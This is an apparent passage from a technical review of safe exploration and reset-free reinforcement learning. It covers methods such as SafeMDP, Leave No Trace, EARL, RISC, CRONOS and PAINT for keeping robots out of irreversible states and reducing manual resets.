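SafeMDP requires the agent to know in advance what its actions do. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops that requirement for environments without randomness. It defines a state as safe if the agent knows enough to get back from it to the seed.

The agent assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. In one test, a robot jumps along a line that gets muddier with distance from the centre. Beyond position 9 on either side, it can't move at all. The seed runs from −3 to 3. When the starting position changes, the landing point of a given jump changes by at most three times as much. If the robot knows that a certain jump takes it from 3 to 0, then the same jump from 3.2 must land within 0.6 of 0. That is inside the seed, so 3.2 is safe.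 The robot can use the same reasoning to certify every position beyond the seed, up to 4, before visiting any of them.

The agent takes an untested action only if every outcome it still considers possible is safe. If its assumptions are right, it is certain never to get stuck. On the muddy course, an explorer that chose jumps at random got stuck after a few actions. On a second course, with hills and much shorter jumps, random exploration didn't get stuck and learned faster than a safe explorer that chose at random among permitted actions. Bıyık and colleagues' method, which chose the actions that most reduced uncertainty, did better than both, but it still hadn't found the whole safe region after 600 actions.

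Both courses had only one dimension. This method has to explore the whole boundary of the safe region, so high dimensions are as much of a problem for it as for Plaut and colleagues' agent.

Randomness makes the problem harder, because an action that has gone well ten times may still go badly on the eleventh. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) let the agent learn about a dangerous action by practising a similar one somewhere safe, which they compare to a tightrope walker practising on a rope a few feet off the ground. The agent receives a function that identifies analogous actions and limits how much their outcome probabilities can differ. It must also know in advance which states are immediately dangerous, but it doesn't need to know which ones lead to danger later.

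Before it tries an action, the agent must identify every possible outcome and a route back from each. A finite amount of practice can miss outcomes that are too rare, so the agent also needs to know a minimum probability, τ, for any outcome that can happen. For every step of the way back, it must already have a close enough analogy in its safe region.

In return, Roderick and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe for an entire run of any length, with high probability, and that it eventually does nearly as well as the best safe policy. They point out that a fixed probability of safety at each step is much weaker, because an agent that runs for long enough will then almost certainly do something dangerous. In two simulated games, their agent and other learners restricted to the same kind of safe set reached no unsafe states. Unrestricted learners reached these averages:

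| Learner without a safety restriction | Unsafe states in the grid game | Unsafe states in the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE, which explores towards likely rewards | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

### Exploring only as much as the task needs

SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, even if the agent only needs to reach one state. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which works alongside any algorithm that suggests which state to visit. If a suggested state is already in the safe region, the agent goes there. Otherwise, it takes the measurements most relevant to that state until it can either certify it or rule it out.

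GoOSE also repeats the three tests until the region stops growing, instead of adding one layer per measurement. On the five-cell map, it would add both D and E in round 4.

In 64 simulated journeys across 16 sites on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. Another method, SEO, had an exploration cost of 0.7% of SafeMDP's, but it took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step and wasn't guaranteed to find a path when one existed.

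Work from 2026 extends the same rules to robots with less computing power and less predictable movements. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead estimates the safety of each cell from a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes only the estimates within a fixed distance λ of it, so each update takes the same time however long the robot has been exploring.

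Their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, without entering an unsafe one. It keeps the tests for reachability and returnability, and still requires known, predictable movements and a known L. Its error bound always includes L·λ, the most that safety could vary within the averaging distance, no matter how many measurements it takes.

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow random movements, such as a rover skidding on sand. The agent must know the probability of each outcome, and it learns the safety values with a Gaussian process. A state counts as returnable only if the agent can guarantee a return to the initial safe set through safe states, however the random movements turn out. Shinde and colleagues also give a version for continuous spaces, which relaxes the original conditions to make the calculation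 manageable.

### Backup policies and regions of recovery

Control engineers usually ask whether a controller can keep a system out of danger rather than whether it can return the system to a particular state. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) applied this idea to a simulated gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but the turbine can also start to hum, and heavy humming damages it. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. In a critical state, the agent can still avoid fatal transitions, but at least one available action would be fatal or lead to a supercritical state.

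A supercritical state can give a high reward. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and the agent can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 2, the reward is about 3.1, compared with an average of 1.17 for the best long-run policy. But even if the agent then cuts fuel at every step, the humming rises to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and then 11.4, which is past the fatal limit.

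Hans and colleagues use a backup policy that leads from critical states back to safe ones. The agent tries an unfamiliar action only if it predicts that the backup policy could then avoid every fatal transition. If it reaches an unknown state, the backup policy takes over. An existing factory controller can serve as the backup policy, even if it is inefficient. The agent can also learn a backup policy by maximising the lowest reward it will encounter, rather than the total reward.

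Both kinds of backup policy kept the simulated turbine safe, and the data was good enough to learn optimal or near-optimal policies. The learned backup, built from just 324 recorded transitions, allowed exploration of a smaller area. Moldovan and Abbeel object that this approach relies on the best estimate of what each action does and ignores how uncertain that estimate is, so it can't prove that the agent is safe.

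Modern control theory defines the safe area as a control-invariant set, a region that some controller can keep the system inside forever. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes such regions, and control barrier functions override actions that would take the system out of them. As Shinde and colleagues note, both methods normally need an accurate model of the system, and the standard computation for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works only for systems with few dimensions.

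Several recent methods learn part of the model while the system runs. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent starting from a known safe set can reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics to a chosen tolerance while staying safe throughout. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports no safety violations in simulations, including one of three connected tanks. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) stresses that every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe over an infinite horizon, since a policy that is safe for the next few steps may end in a state like the humming turbine's.

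*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets the agent temporarily leave the control-invariant set. The paper defines a state as recoverable if a backup policy can return the system to the set within N steps. The allowed probability of failure can vary from step to step, so the total risk can stay bounded even if the agent leaves the set repeatedly. If the allowed probability starts at 0.5% and halves at each step, the total never exceeds 1%. By the twentieth step, though, the allowed probability is about one in 100 million, and few learned models are accurate enough to verify that.

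In autonomous driving, the recovery target can be the set of states from which the car's existing policy can continue safely. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) proves that its method finds the fastest safe way back to that set from every state where safe recovery is possible.

None of these regions has to contain the start state. A rover that can stand still forever at the bottom of a crater is in a control-invariant set, which may be enough in control engineering. If a robot has to restart its task, the region must also include a route to the start, as it does in SafeMDP.

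### What the guarantees rest on

The guarantees for learning agents differ mainly in what the designer has to supply before the agent's first step.

| Method | What the agent must know | What it learns | Guarantee if that knowledge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Correct prior beliefs about the environment | Which moves are possible | Return to the current home with probability δ, per plan |
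| SafeMDP and GoOSE | A safe seed, where actions lead, how smoothly safety varies | Safety of each state | No unsafe state in the whole run, with high probability |
| Bıyık and colleagues | A safe seed, how smoothly outcomes vary | Where actions lead | A way back to the seed, with certainty |
| Roderick and colleagues | A safe seed, immediate dangers, analogies, the minimum probability τ | Probabilities of outcomes | No dangerous action in the whole run, with high probability |
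| Murali and colleagues | A safe seed, where actions lead, the constant L | Safety of each state | No unsafe state in the whole run, with high probability |

If the seed is wrong, the agent can fail on its first move. The effects of a wrong prior can take longer to appear. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, an agent that gives a ramp a 99.9% chance of being climbable will accept the drop below it if the required probability of return is 99%. If only half of such ramps are climbable, half of those drops leave the agent stuck, even though its calculation is correct given its beliefs.

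The minimum probability, τ, in Roderick and colleagues' method can fail in a similar way. Suppose the designer sets τ at 1%. An outcome with a 1% probability has less than a 0.1% chance of going unseen in 688 tries, so after 688 tries the agent could reasonably rule out any outcome it hasn't seen. But if a fall has a probability of 0.1%, the agent will see no falls in 688 tries about half the time.

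These methods also protect the agent only against hazards its designers specified. The SafeMDP rover experiment defined safety by slope, so loose sand on gentle ground would have counted as safe.

Smoothness may be the hardest assumption to get right, because setting L too high can stop exploration and setting it too low can make exploration unsafe. On the five-cell map, the rover entered B because a value of 1.2 at A guaranteed at least 0.2 one metre away. If the designer had set L at 2, the worst case at B would have been −0.8, and the rover would never have left A. If L is really 2 but the designer sets it at 1, the rover would enter B even if its value were −0.8. Two measurements that differ by more than L allows would reveal the mistake, but the rover might have to enter the trap to make the second one.

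## Simulation experiments on learning to return

Safe exploration methods need a designer to supply reliable knowledge before the agent's first step. Without that knowledge, an agent can still learn to return to its start state by trial and error, just as it learns the task. It will sometimes get stuck, so researchers measure how well it learns the task and how many manual resets it needs.

### A return policy with a veto

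Leave No Trace (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017) established the design that later experiments followed. A task policy and a return policy take turns controlling one simulated robot, each for a limited number of steps. The task policy receives the ordinary task reward, while the return policy receives more reward the closer the robot gets to a start state. For a running robot, the return reward depends on its distance from the starting point and whether it is upright. Both policies can learn from all the recorded experience, including steps the other policy controlled.

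The algorithm also uses the return policy to block risky actions. The return policy's Q-value for an action estimates how well a return would go if the robot took that action first. If the task policy chooses an action whose Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot doesn't take it and the return policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. The robot can go further as the return policy improves.

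The meaning of the threshold depends on the return reward. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is the probability of a successful return, apart from the effect of discounting. But in the robot tasks, the reward was between 0 and 1 at every step and γ was 0.99, so Q-values could range from 0 to 100. Suppose the robot gets no reward on the way back and 1 per step once it arrives. A threshold of 10 then allows it to go up to 229 steps from home, while a threshold of 80 allows only 22.

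Q-values can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, where the veto matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore usually trained 20 Q-functions from different random initializations and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The agent can abort when any of the 20 values is too low, when their average is too low, or only when all of them are too low. The choice made little difference in the robot tasks. In a grid world, the agent explored efficiently only under the last and most optimistic rule, and under the other two it failed to solve the task at high thresholds. With a single Q-function, an agent learning to push a puck failed at the task and still needed many manual resets.

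The veto misses some mistakes. The agent then can't easily tell whether it is in a trap or just has a poor return policy, so it uses a rough test. If N return attempts in a row fail to reach a start state, it calls for a manual reset. A small N causes some unnecessary resets, and a large N leaves the agent stuck in traps, learning nothing.

### Grid worlds, a puck and a cliff

One grid world had two equally rewarding goals, and the agent could leave only one of them. Most early aborts occurred on the square next to the goal it could not leave. In a grid experiment, raising the early-abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

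One of the larger experiments used a robot arm that could knock its puck out of reach, and another used a running robot, the "cheetah", that could fall off a 14-metre cliff. Falling didn't end the episode, so the cheetah stayed at the bottom until it called for a reset. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with an agent that had no return policy and received a manual reset after every episode.

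In the puck task, Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly than the comparison agent but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. In the cliff task, it needed about a tenth as many resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because the comparison agent spent much of its training time at the bottom of the cliff, waiting for the episode to end.

Further tests varied the two settings separately:

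| Change | Puck | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for early aborts | 33% fewer manual resets at a threshold of 80, with nearly the same reward | A threshold of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of manual resets |
| More return attempts before a manual reset | 64% fewer resets than the comparison agent with one attempt, and 2.5 times fewer again with four | Almost no manual resets, with no loss of reward |

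An agent with four attempts needed about 14% as many resets with the puck as the comparison agent did, but its reward also fell by up to a quarter. These figures are medians of only those runs, out of five, that solved the task.

The return policy can also be the skill the designer wants the agent to learn. In a peg-insertion task, the peg started in its hole, the task policy pulled it out and the return policy put it back. An early abort gave the return policy control as soon as a return looked doubtful, so it practised first from just outside the hole and then from gradually further away. A comparison agent practised only insertion, with the simulator pulling the peg out after every episode, and never learned to insert it.

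Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. A real robot's first fall from a cliff might destroy it. The experiments also used the simulator's exact record of the robot's position to decide whether it had returned. A real robot would have to infer its position from noisy sensors.

### Why practising only the task fails

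An agent may need a return policy even if it can't get permanently stuck. The ball-in-cup agent described earlier could always have let the ball drop and tried again, but it earned more by holding on to it. With a return policy that was rewarded for letting the ball hang still below the cup, the agent learned the task without manual resets.

EARL, a 2021 benchmark of six simulated robot tasks by Sharma and colleagues, has a separate score for each of their two settings, deployment and continuing. The deployment score comes from tests every 10,000 training steps and adds up the shortfall

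J(π*) − J(πₜ)

over the whole of training, where J is the expected return from a start state, π* is the best policy and πₜ is the agent's best guess at step t. A method that learns slowly therefore scores worse than one that reaches the same final policy quickly. The continuing score is the average reward per step during training.

The door-closing task shows how far the scores can diverge:

| | Task policy only | Task and return policies |
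|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step during training | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Final score from a start state, out of 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The small difference in the first row is well within the variation between runs. An agent that closes the door once and leaves it closed can look as good as one that has learned to close it, until both are tested again with the door open.

### What happened when resets became rare

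The EARL tasks allow one reset every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rarer for the simulated cheetah and fish, performance fell, partly because of how the standard algorithm learns values. It updates each state's value using the estimate for the next state, which depends on the estimate for the state after that, and so on. A reset breaks this chain. Without resets, errors can pass along 100,000 steps or more and make learning unstable. Treating every thousandth step as an ending worked for the cheetah but not for the fish.

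Existing methods for learning without resets did better than the standard algorithm on several EARL tasks, but no method made progress in a simulated kitchen with a microwave, a burner and cabinets. Sharma and colleagues mapped where the agents spent their time and found that frequent resets had kept them near the start and goal states. Without frequent resets, a gripper drifted into the corners of its table, a peg got stuck around the box it was supposed to go into, and a walking robot wandered away from its goals.

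### Returning to somewhere more useful

An agent may learn better by practising from states other than its start state. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, introduced VaPRL, which chooses a practice state for each attempt. The agent picks the state closest to the start among those in its data whose estimated value for reaching the goal is at least ε. A robot learning to close a door begins with the door almost closed and works up to starting with it wide open.

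VaPRL needed fewer than 20 manual resets in each task, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than an agent with ordinary episodes. It also outperformed that agent at moving a mug to one of four places. To check that the practice states were responsible for its performance, its designers had the simulator place agents directly in the states that different methods would choose, and VaPRL's choices still gave the best results. They restricted the method to communicating environments and suggested building walls around a workspace if objects might leave it.

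*A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduces MEDAL, a method that sends the agent back to states that appear in demonstrations of the task. MEDAL trains a classifier C(s) to distinguish demonstrated states from those the return policy visits. The return policy's reward is −log(1 − C(s)), which is larger the higher the classifier's estimate that a state is demonstrated. The demonstrated states include easy starting points near the goal and harder ones near the start state.

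They compared the final policies on three EARL tasks, with 1 as the highest possible score:

| Method | Where the agent goes between attempts | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy only | Nowhere in particular | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward | The start state | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | Unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | States it can nearly solve the task from | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
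| MEDAL | Demonstrated states | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary episodes | The start state, by frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forward-backward method is the two-policy scheme of Leave No Trace without the veto. MEDAL's 0.40 on the peg task is an average over only five runs, with a standard error of 0.16. That average is clearly better than zero but far below the results with frequent resets.

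Two years later, *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISC, a method that matched or beat ordinary episodic training on both the door and peg tasks. RISC changes when the agent switches between its two goals. The agent becomes more likely to switch when it estimates that it is very likely to reach its current goal, because it would learn little from continuing.

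The way RISC calculates values mattered even more than this switching rule. When control passes to the other policy, an algorithm can treat the last state as terminal or keep counting the reward the first policy would have earned had it continued. Treating the state as terminal makes one policy's values depend on what the other does, so the values to be learned keep changing as both policies learn. RISC keeps counting the reward, and its performance fell significantly when Patil and colleagues removed this feature. Sharma and colleagues' fix for the cheetah treated the last state as terminal, but only one policy was learning there and the cut-off points were fixed.

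Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and then practise inside those predictions. These agents beat earlier methods on seven of eight tasks, without demonstrations or a reward signal from the environment. But without resets, an agent good at exploring could spend much of its time in irrelevant places. Regularly sending it to start and goal states improved results on the three hardest tasks.

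Patil and colleagues judged the mug and door tasks close to saturated and noted that none of the environments they studied had irreversible states. RISC's success is therefore little evidence of how it would perform where an agent can push its peg off the table, and they warned that its more aggressive exploration might cause problems in such environments.

### Learned recovery zones

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) dealt with dangerous states by retreating to a nearby safe state, because going all the way back to the start can be impractical. Their agent learns a risk value for each action:

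Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the current state breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the next state and action. This is the discounted probability of a violation. When the risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and tries to reduce it. The task policy then learns from the result as if the robot had taken the action it proposed. Without that relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded, since it couldn't learn that its unsafe proposals led nowhere.

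Before training, the agent learns from recorded examples of violations, such as a robot knocking over blocks. Removing this step hurt performance much more than stopping the risk estimates from updating during training. In a task of pulling out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good results, although the main experiments used 20,000. Across six simulated tasks, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than with the next best method.

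A violation still ended the episode and triggered a reset, so these experiments measure how well agents avoid violations, not whether they can run unattended. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, which means the agent had recognised the danger but failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that if a recovery policy is too hard to learn, the agent could instead ask for human help when it detects danger.

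### Large pretrained robot policies

The robot policies that researchers now fine-tune are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn from large collections of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then adapts them to particular tasks. *EXPO-FT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning these models on real robots, still needs a person to reset the scene between episodes.

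Wu and colleagues tested whether such models can manage with fewer resets in CRONOS, their simulated benchmark. It has 16 tasks spread over four scenes, each with two objects and two places to put them. The robot gets 80 steps to carry out an instruction, then receives another for the same scene. Between resets, it starts each new instruction with the objects wherever it left them.

| Scene reset | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
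|---|---|---|
| Every 80 steps (each task) | 65% | 65% |
| Every 320 steps (four tasks) | 37% | 25% |
| Every 2,560 steps (32 tasks) | 0% | 2% |

Even the rarest of these resets came about 40 times as often as the most frequent ones in EARL, although the amount of movement per step differs between the two.

One cause, the arm's starting position, was easy to correct. The demonstrations used in pretraining usually began with the arm in the same position, so the models did worse when a new task began with the arm wherever the last one had left it. Moving the arm back between tasks required no human help and raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every 320 steps and by 10 points with resets every 2,560. Wu and colleagues kept this step in all their later experiments.

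The drifting objects were a harder problem. Success peaked just after each reset and then fell as they dropped off the table or moved out of reach. Wu and colleagues tried several remedies on SpatialVLA, all compared with a reset every 2,560 steps:

| Strategy | Result on familiar layouts |
|---|---|
| Periodic resets only | 14% success |
| Resets every 320 steps at first, then every 2,560 | 40% success |
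| Periodic resets plus a reset whenever the scene is unrecoverable | 64% success |
| Periodic resets plus a learned return task | No better than periodic resets only |
| The learned return task plus a task that rearranges the scene | Failed to learn any task |

Resetting unrecoverable scenes brought success almost to the level achieved with a reset before every task. This might have been only because it used more resets, so Wu and colleagues also compared the strategies at a fixed total of 1,000 resets. Resetting unrecoverable scenes was still the most effective, with or without the periodic resets.

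They say the learned return failed because putting an object back on the table is about as hard to learn as the original task, and because the robot can lose the object while practising. The return task therefore used up training time without keeping the scene usable.

With the arm returning automatically and a longer training run, models trained with resets every 320 steps also did better on unfamiliar layouts than those trained with a reset for every task. When objects overlapped or touched, rarer resets raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 55.2% to 64.3% and OpenVLA's from 55.4% to 59.3%. The gap was wider when the robot had to carry out several tasks in a row. By the fourth task, the models trained with rarer resets succeeded about two to three times as often.

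EARL had produced a similar result with much smaller policies. When the mug task started from random states, performance fell by 37.4% for an agent trained with frequent resets, but by 14.3% for the forward-backward method and 2% for VaPRL.

Resetting too soon can also waste experience. Simulated navigation robots normally start again after every collision. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reset the scene only after a second collision, while still penalising the first. After 50,000 training steps, success had risen from 93% to 96% in the training scene and from 74% to 80% in a new one. The robots got more practice around awkward obstacles, and the limit on collisions kept them from spending too long stuck against a wall.

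### Why a learned return helped in one case and not the other

Leave No Trace and the EARL methods learned useful return behavior, while the return behavior learned in CRONOS achieved nothing. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to a single cause.

Model size is the most obvious difference. A policy for EARL's mug task has roughly 70,000 parameters and receives exact positions as input, while OpenVLA has 7 billion, SpatialVLA has 4 billion, and both work from images. The learning algorithms also differ. The EARL agents stored millions of steps and learned from them repeatedly, so they could still learn from a failed return much later. The CRONOS models discarded their experience after each update, so time spent on a second task probably set back their learning more.

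Returning to the start state was also easier in some of the older tasks. Opening a door only reverses one simple movement, and the door can't leave its hinges. A CRONOS robot has to find, grasp and place an object again, and a mistake can put that object out of reach for every later task in the same scene. EARL gives each task its own scene, so a mistake in one task can't affect another.

CRONOS also tested only part of Leave No Trace. Its learned return is an extra instruction, such as "put the object on the table", that alternates with the main task. CRONOS lacks both the veto on risky actions and the rule that triggers a manual reset after repeated failures. Those two parts account for many of the resets that Leave No Trace avoided in 2017. The training algorithm in CRONOS estimates the value of states but not of individual actions, so adding the veto would take more than changing a setting.

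The best strategy in CRONOS is similar to that of the older Leave No Trace. It calls for a reset when the robot can no longer continue, while Leave No Trace calls for one after N failed attempts. CRONOS can detect the problem immediately because it checks the simulator's record of where everything is. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a real robot would have to recognise the problem from its cameras. Xie and colleagues had trained agents to detect irreversible states themselves and ask for help, but not with models of this size.

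To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to change them one at a time, for example by training a small policy in the CRONOS scenes or giving a large model the veto. Even then, a simulator could not show how much effort or loss the resets would involve in practice, because it restores any scene perfectly and without effort. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, but their method counts each as one reset. The CRONOS check detects only objects that have fallen or are out of reach, so it would miss a broken glass if the pieces stayed on the table.

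## Simulation experiments on recognising and penalising irreversible actions

CRONOS uses a simulator's records to find out whether an agent is stuck. Most agents can't consult such records and must rely on their own experience, and perhaps on a person willing to answer a few questions. Researchers have used both sources to estimate which actions an agent can undo, so that it can avoid the others or at least ask for help promptly.

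### Learning from the order of events

If one state always comes before another in an agent's experience, an irreversible step probably separates them. Grinsztajn and colleagues turn this idea into a prediction task that needs no human labels, because the recording already contains the right answer. For two states s and s′ that occur in the same run, their precedence estimator is

ψ(s, s′) = the probability that s′ comes later than s,

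when we pick one visit to each state at random. If the agent moves back and forth between them forever, both orders are equally common and ψ = 0.5. If it can reach s′ from s but never comes back, ψ = 1.

An action's score, which Grinsztajn and colleagues call its empirical reversibility, is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that the action might lead to. They prove that

φ̄(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a) / 2,

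where φ̄ is the score and φ_π is the true probability that the agent ever returns to s under its current policy. Doubling the score therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of return.

In the cube task, an arm that always places fast and then retrieves repeatedly moves the cube from the area to the tray and back, until a placement puts it on the floor. The tray comes before the area exactly as often as it comes after, so ψ(tray, area) = 0.5. The area never follows the floor, so ψ(floor, area) = 0. The score of a fast placement is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475, and doubling it gives the true chance of return, 0.95.

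The limit can also be very loose. Suppose the cube starts in the tray, and a poor gripper retrieves it 1% of the time and otherwise knocks it onto the floor. From the area, the arm always puts the cube back in the tray. The chance of return after that placement is only 1%, but the two orders are still equally common, so the placement scores 0.5. The retrieval scores only 0.005, but by then the cube is already in the tray. A low score is therefore good evidence that an action is hard to undo, but a high score doesn't show that it is easy to undo.

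The bound also applies only to the agent's current policy. To show that no policy can be sure of returning within K steps, the score must fall below half of the ρᴷ given earlier. For an agent choosing at random among four moves, this threshold is 1/32 for a two-step return, but for the 17-step detour in Sokoban it is far too small for any trained classifier to resolve.

### A penalty and a veto

A neural network receives two observations from the same run, in shuffled order, and predicts which came first. Grinsztajn and colleagues use its predictions in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition seems too hard to reverse, so the agent can still take the step if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-Aware Control (RAC) rejects any action that scores below a threshold and draws again from the policy until an action passes. An action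 that the agent repeatedly takes and undoes scores about 0.5, so useful RAC thresholds are below that.

They tried both the RAE penalty and the veto on Cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. With the usual reward removed and only the penalty left, the agent still learned to balance the pole for the maximum of 200 steps. They then extended the task to 50,000 steps and applied the veto to a policy that chose its moves at random. The estimator had learned from random runs averaging only 20 steps, yet with a suitable threshold the pole seemed to stay up indefinitely. Two standard algorithms trained on the task reward kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. Cartpole is a favourable test for the method, however, because an agent succeeds in this task by staying where recovery is easy.

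In a task called Turf, the agent crosses a small garden to reach a goal. Every square of grass it steps on turns brown permanently, but the task reward does not penalise this. An ordinary agent walked over the grass, while one with the RAE penalty learned to keep to the stone path. With the veto threshold set at 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass throughout training, although it learned more slowly. Lower thresholds allowed some damage, and above 0.4 the agent could not reach the goal.

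In Sokoban, an untrained agent wastes much of its exploration in positions from which it can no longer win. Adding the RAE penalty to a standard algorithm improved its performance, and the resulting agent consistently solved all 1,000 levels. A veto on irreversible actions would work less well here, because some levels require pushing a box against a wall, which can't be undone.

The right threshold also depends on how random the environment is. Grinsztajn and colleagues placed a randomly acting agent near a cliff, with a wind that sometimes pushed it towards the edge, and measured how many of 250 steps it survived:

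| Chance of a push at each step | No veto | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 56 | 80 | 249 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 27 | 86 | 239 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 13 | 152 | 250 |

A threshold of 0.1 gave complete protection in still air but very little in a light wind. The threshold that worked here at every wind strength was 0.4, which is right at the upper limit at which the Turf agent could still reach its goal.

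### How a habit can fool the estimator

Suppose a cleaning robot always cleans the kitchen before the hall. Every recording shows the kitchen first, so the classifier will probably treat the step into the hall as irreversible, although the robot could turn round at any time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot has zero chance of going back under its current policy. The mistake is to conclude that the building prevents it from going back.

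To limit this problem, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on their agents' policies changing as they learn and on a bonus in the training objective for less predictable behaviour. For Sokoban, and for the veto in Cartpole and Turf, they went further and trained the estimator on recordings of a random agent, which has no habits. This works in small environments, but in a larger one a random agent may never reach the states that matter, an objection that Grinsztajn and colleagues themselves raise against an earlier method.

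### Asking a person when the agent got stuck

In PAINT, Xie and colleagues avoid the problem of habits by getting yes-or-no reversibility labels from a person. Along any run, the label can switch only once, from reversible to irreversible. Suppose the agent passes through an irreversible state x and later through a reversible state y. By definition, the agent can get from y to a start state, so it can also get there from x by going through y. Since the agent reached x from the start, x is in the same component as the start, which contradicts its label.

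This is why binary search works. Each answer halves the stretch of the run that could contain the switch, so labelling 100,000 states takes about 17 questions.

PAINT trains a classifier on these labels. When the classifier estimates less than a 0.5 probability that the current state is reversible, the agent takes a few hundred random actions to collect more examples of being stuck, then requests a reset. The person answers the questions when they come to reset the agent, so nobody has to watch the training.

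The labels also change how the agent learns values. After an action a in state s, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards one of two targets:

- r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], the usual one, if the next state s′ is reversible
- (R_min − ε) / (1 − γ), if s′ is irreversible

Here R_min is the lowest reward in the task, so the second target is the value of getting slightly less than the worst reward forever. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this target is −10. The agent doesn't need to spend time in a trap to learn how bad it is. For states not yet labelled, PAINT averages the two targets, weighted by the classifier's estimate.

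Xie and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, any action leading to a reversible state then has a higher value than any action leading to an irreversible one. Their result for random environments is much weaker. At γ = 0.99, it applies only if one action is at least 100 times as likely as the other to keep the agent in a reversible state, so it doesn't cover a choice between a placement that never loses the cube and one that loses it half the time.

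Errors in the classifier matter too. If its estimate is off by at most δ in every state, the value of the resulting policy falls short of the best by at most

2δ (R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)².

With rewards between 0 and 1 and the same ε and γ, a classifier error of 0.01 gives a bound of 220 on the shortfall, although no policy can earn more than 100. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 10, the classifier must be accurate to within about 0.0005 everywhere. The bound shows that better labels help, but the evidence for PAINT comes from its experiments.

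| Task | The agent is stuck when | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | The mug lies beyond a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | The peg has fallen off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running cheetah | The cheetah is on its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

On the two object tasks, PAINT needed roughly 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. Leave No Trace needed many more, as did RAE with an added rule for requesting resets. PAINT also requested interventions less often as training went on. On the cheetah task, it needed about as many resets as an agent that received the true label at every step.

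These agents had some help that a new robot might lack. In the mug task, they started with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. The simulator also supplied the labels in place of a person, and in the main experiments they were always correct. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of errors in a maze by making a fifth of the labels wrong, either inside the traps or next to them. Taking a majority vote over ten neighbouring states gave success rates of 60% and 80%. In the same maze, requesting labels only when the classifier was unsure cut their number from about 3,000 to under 100 with similar success.

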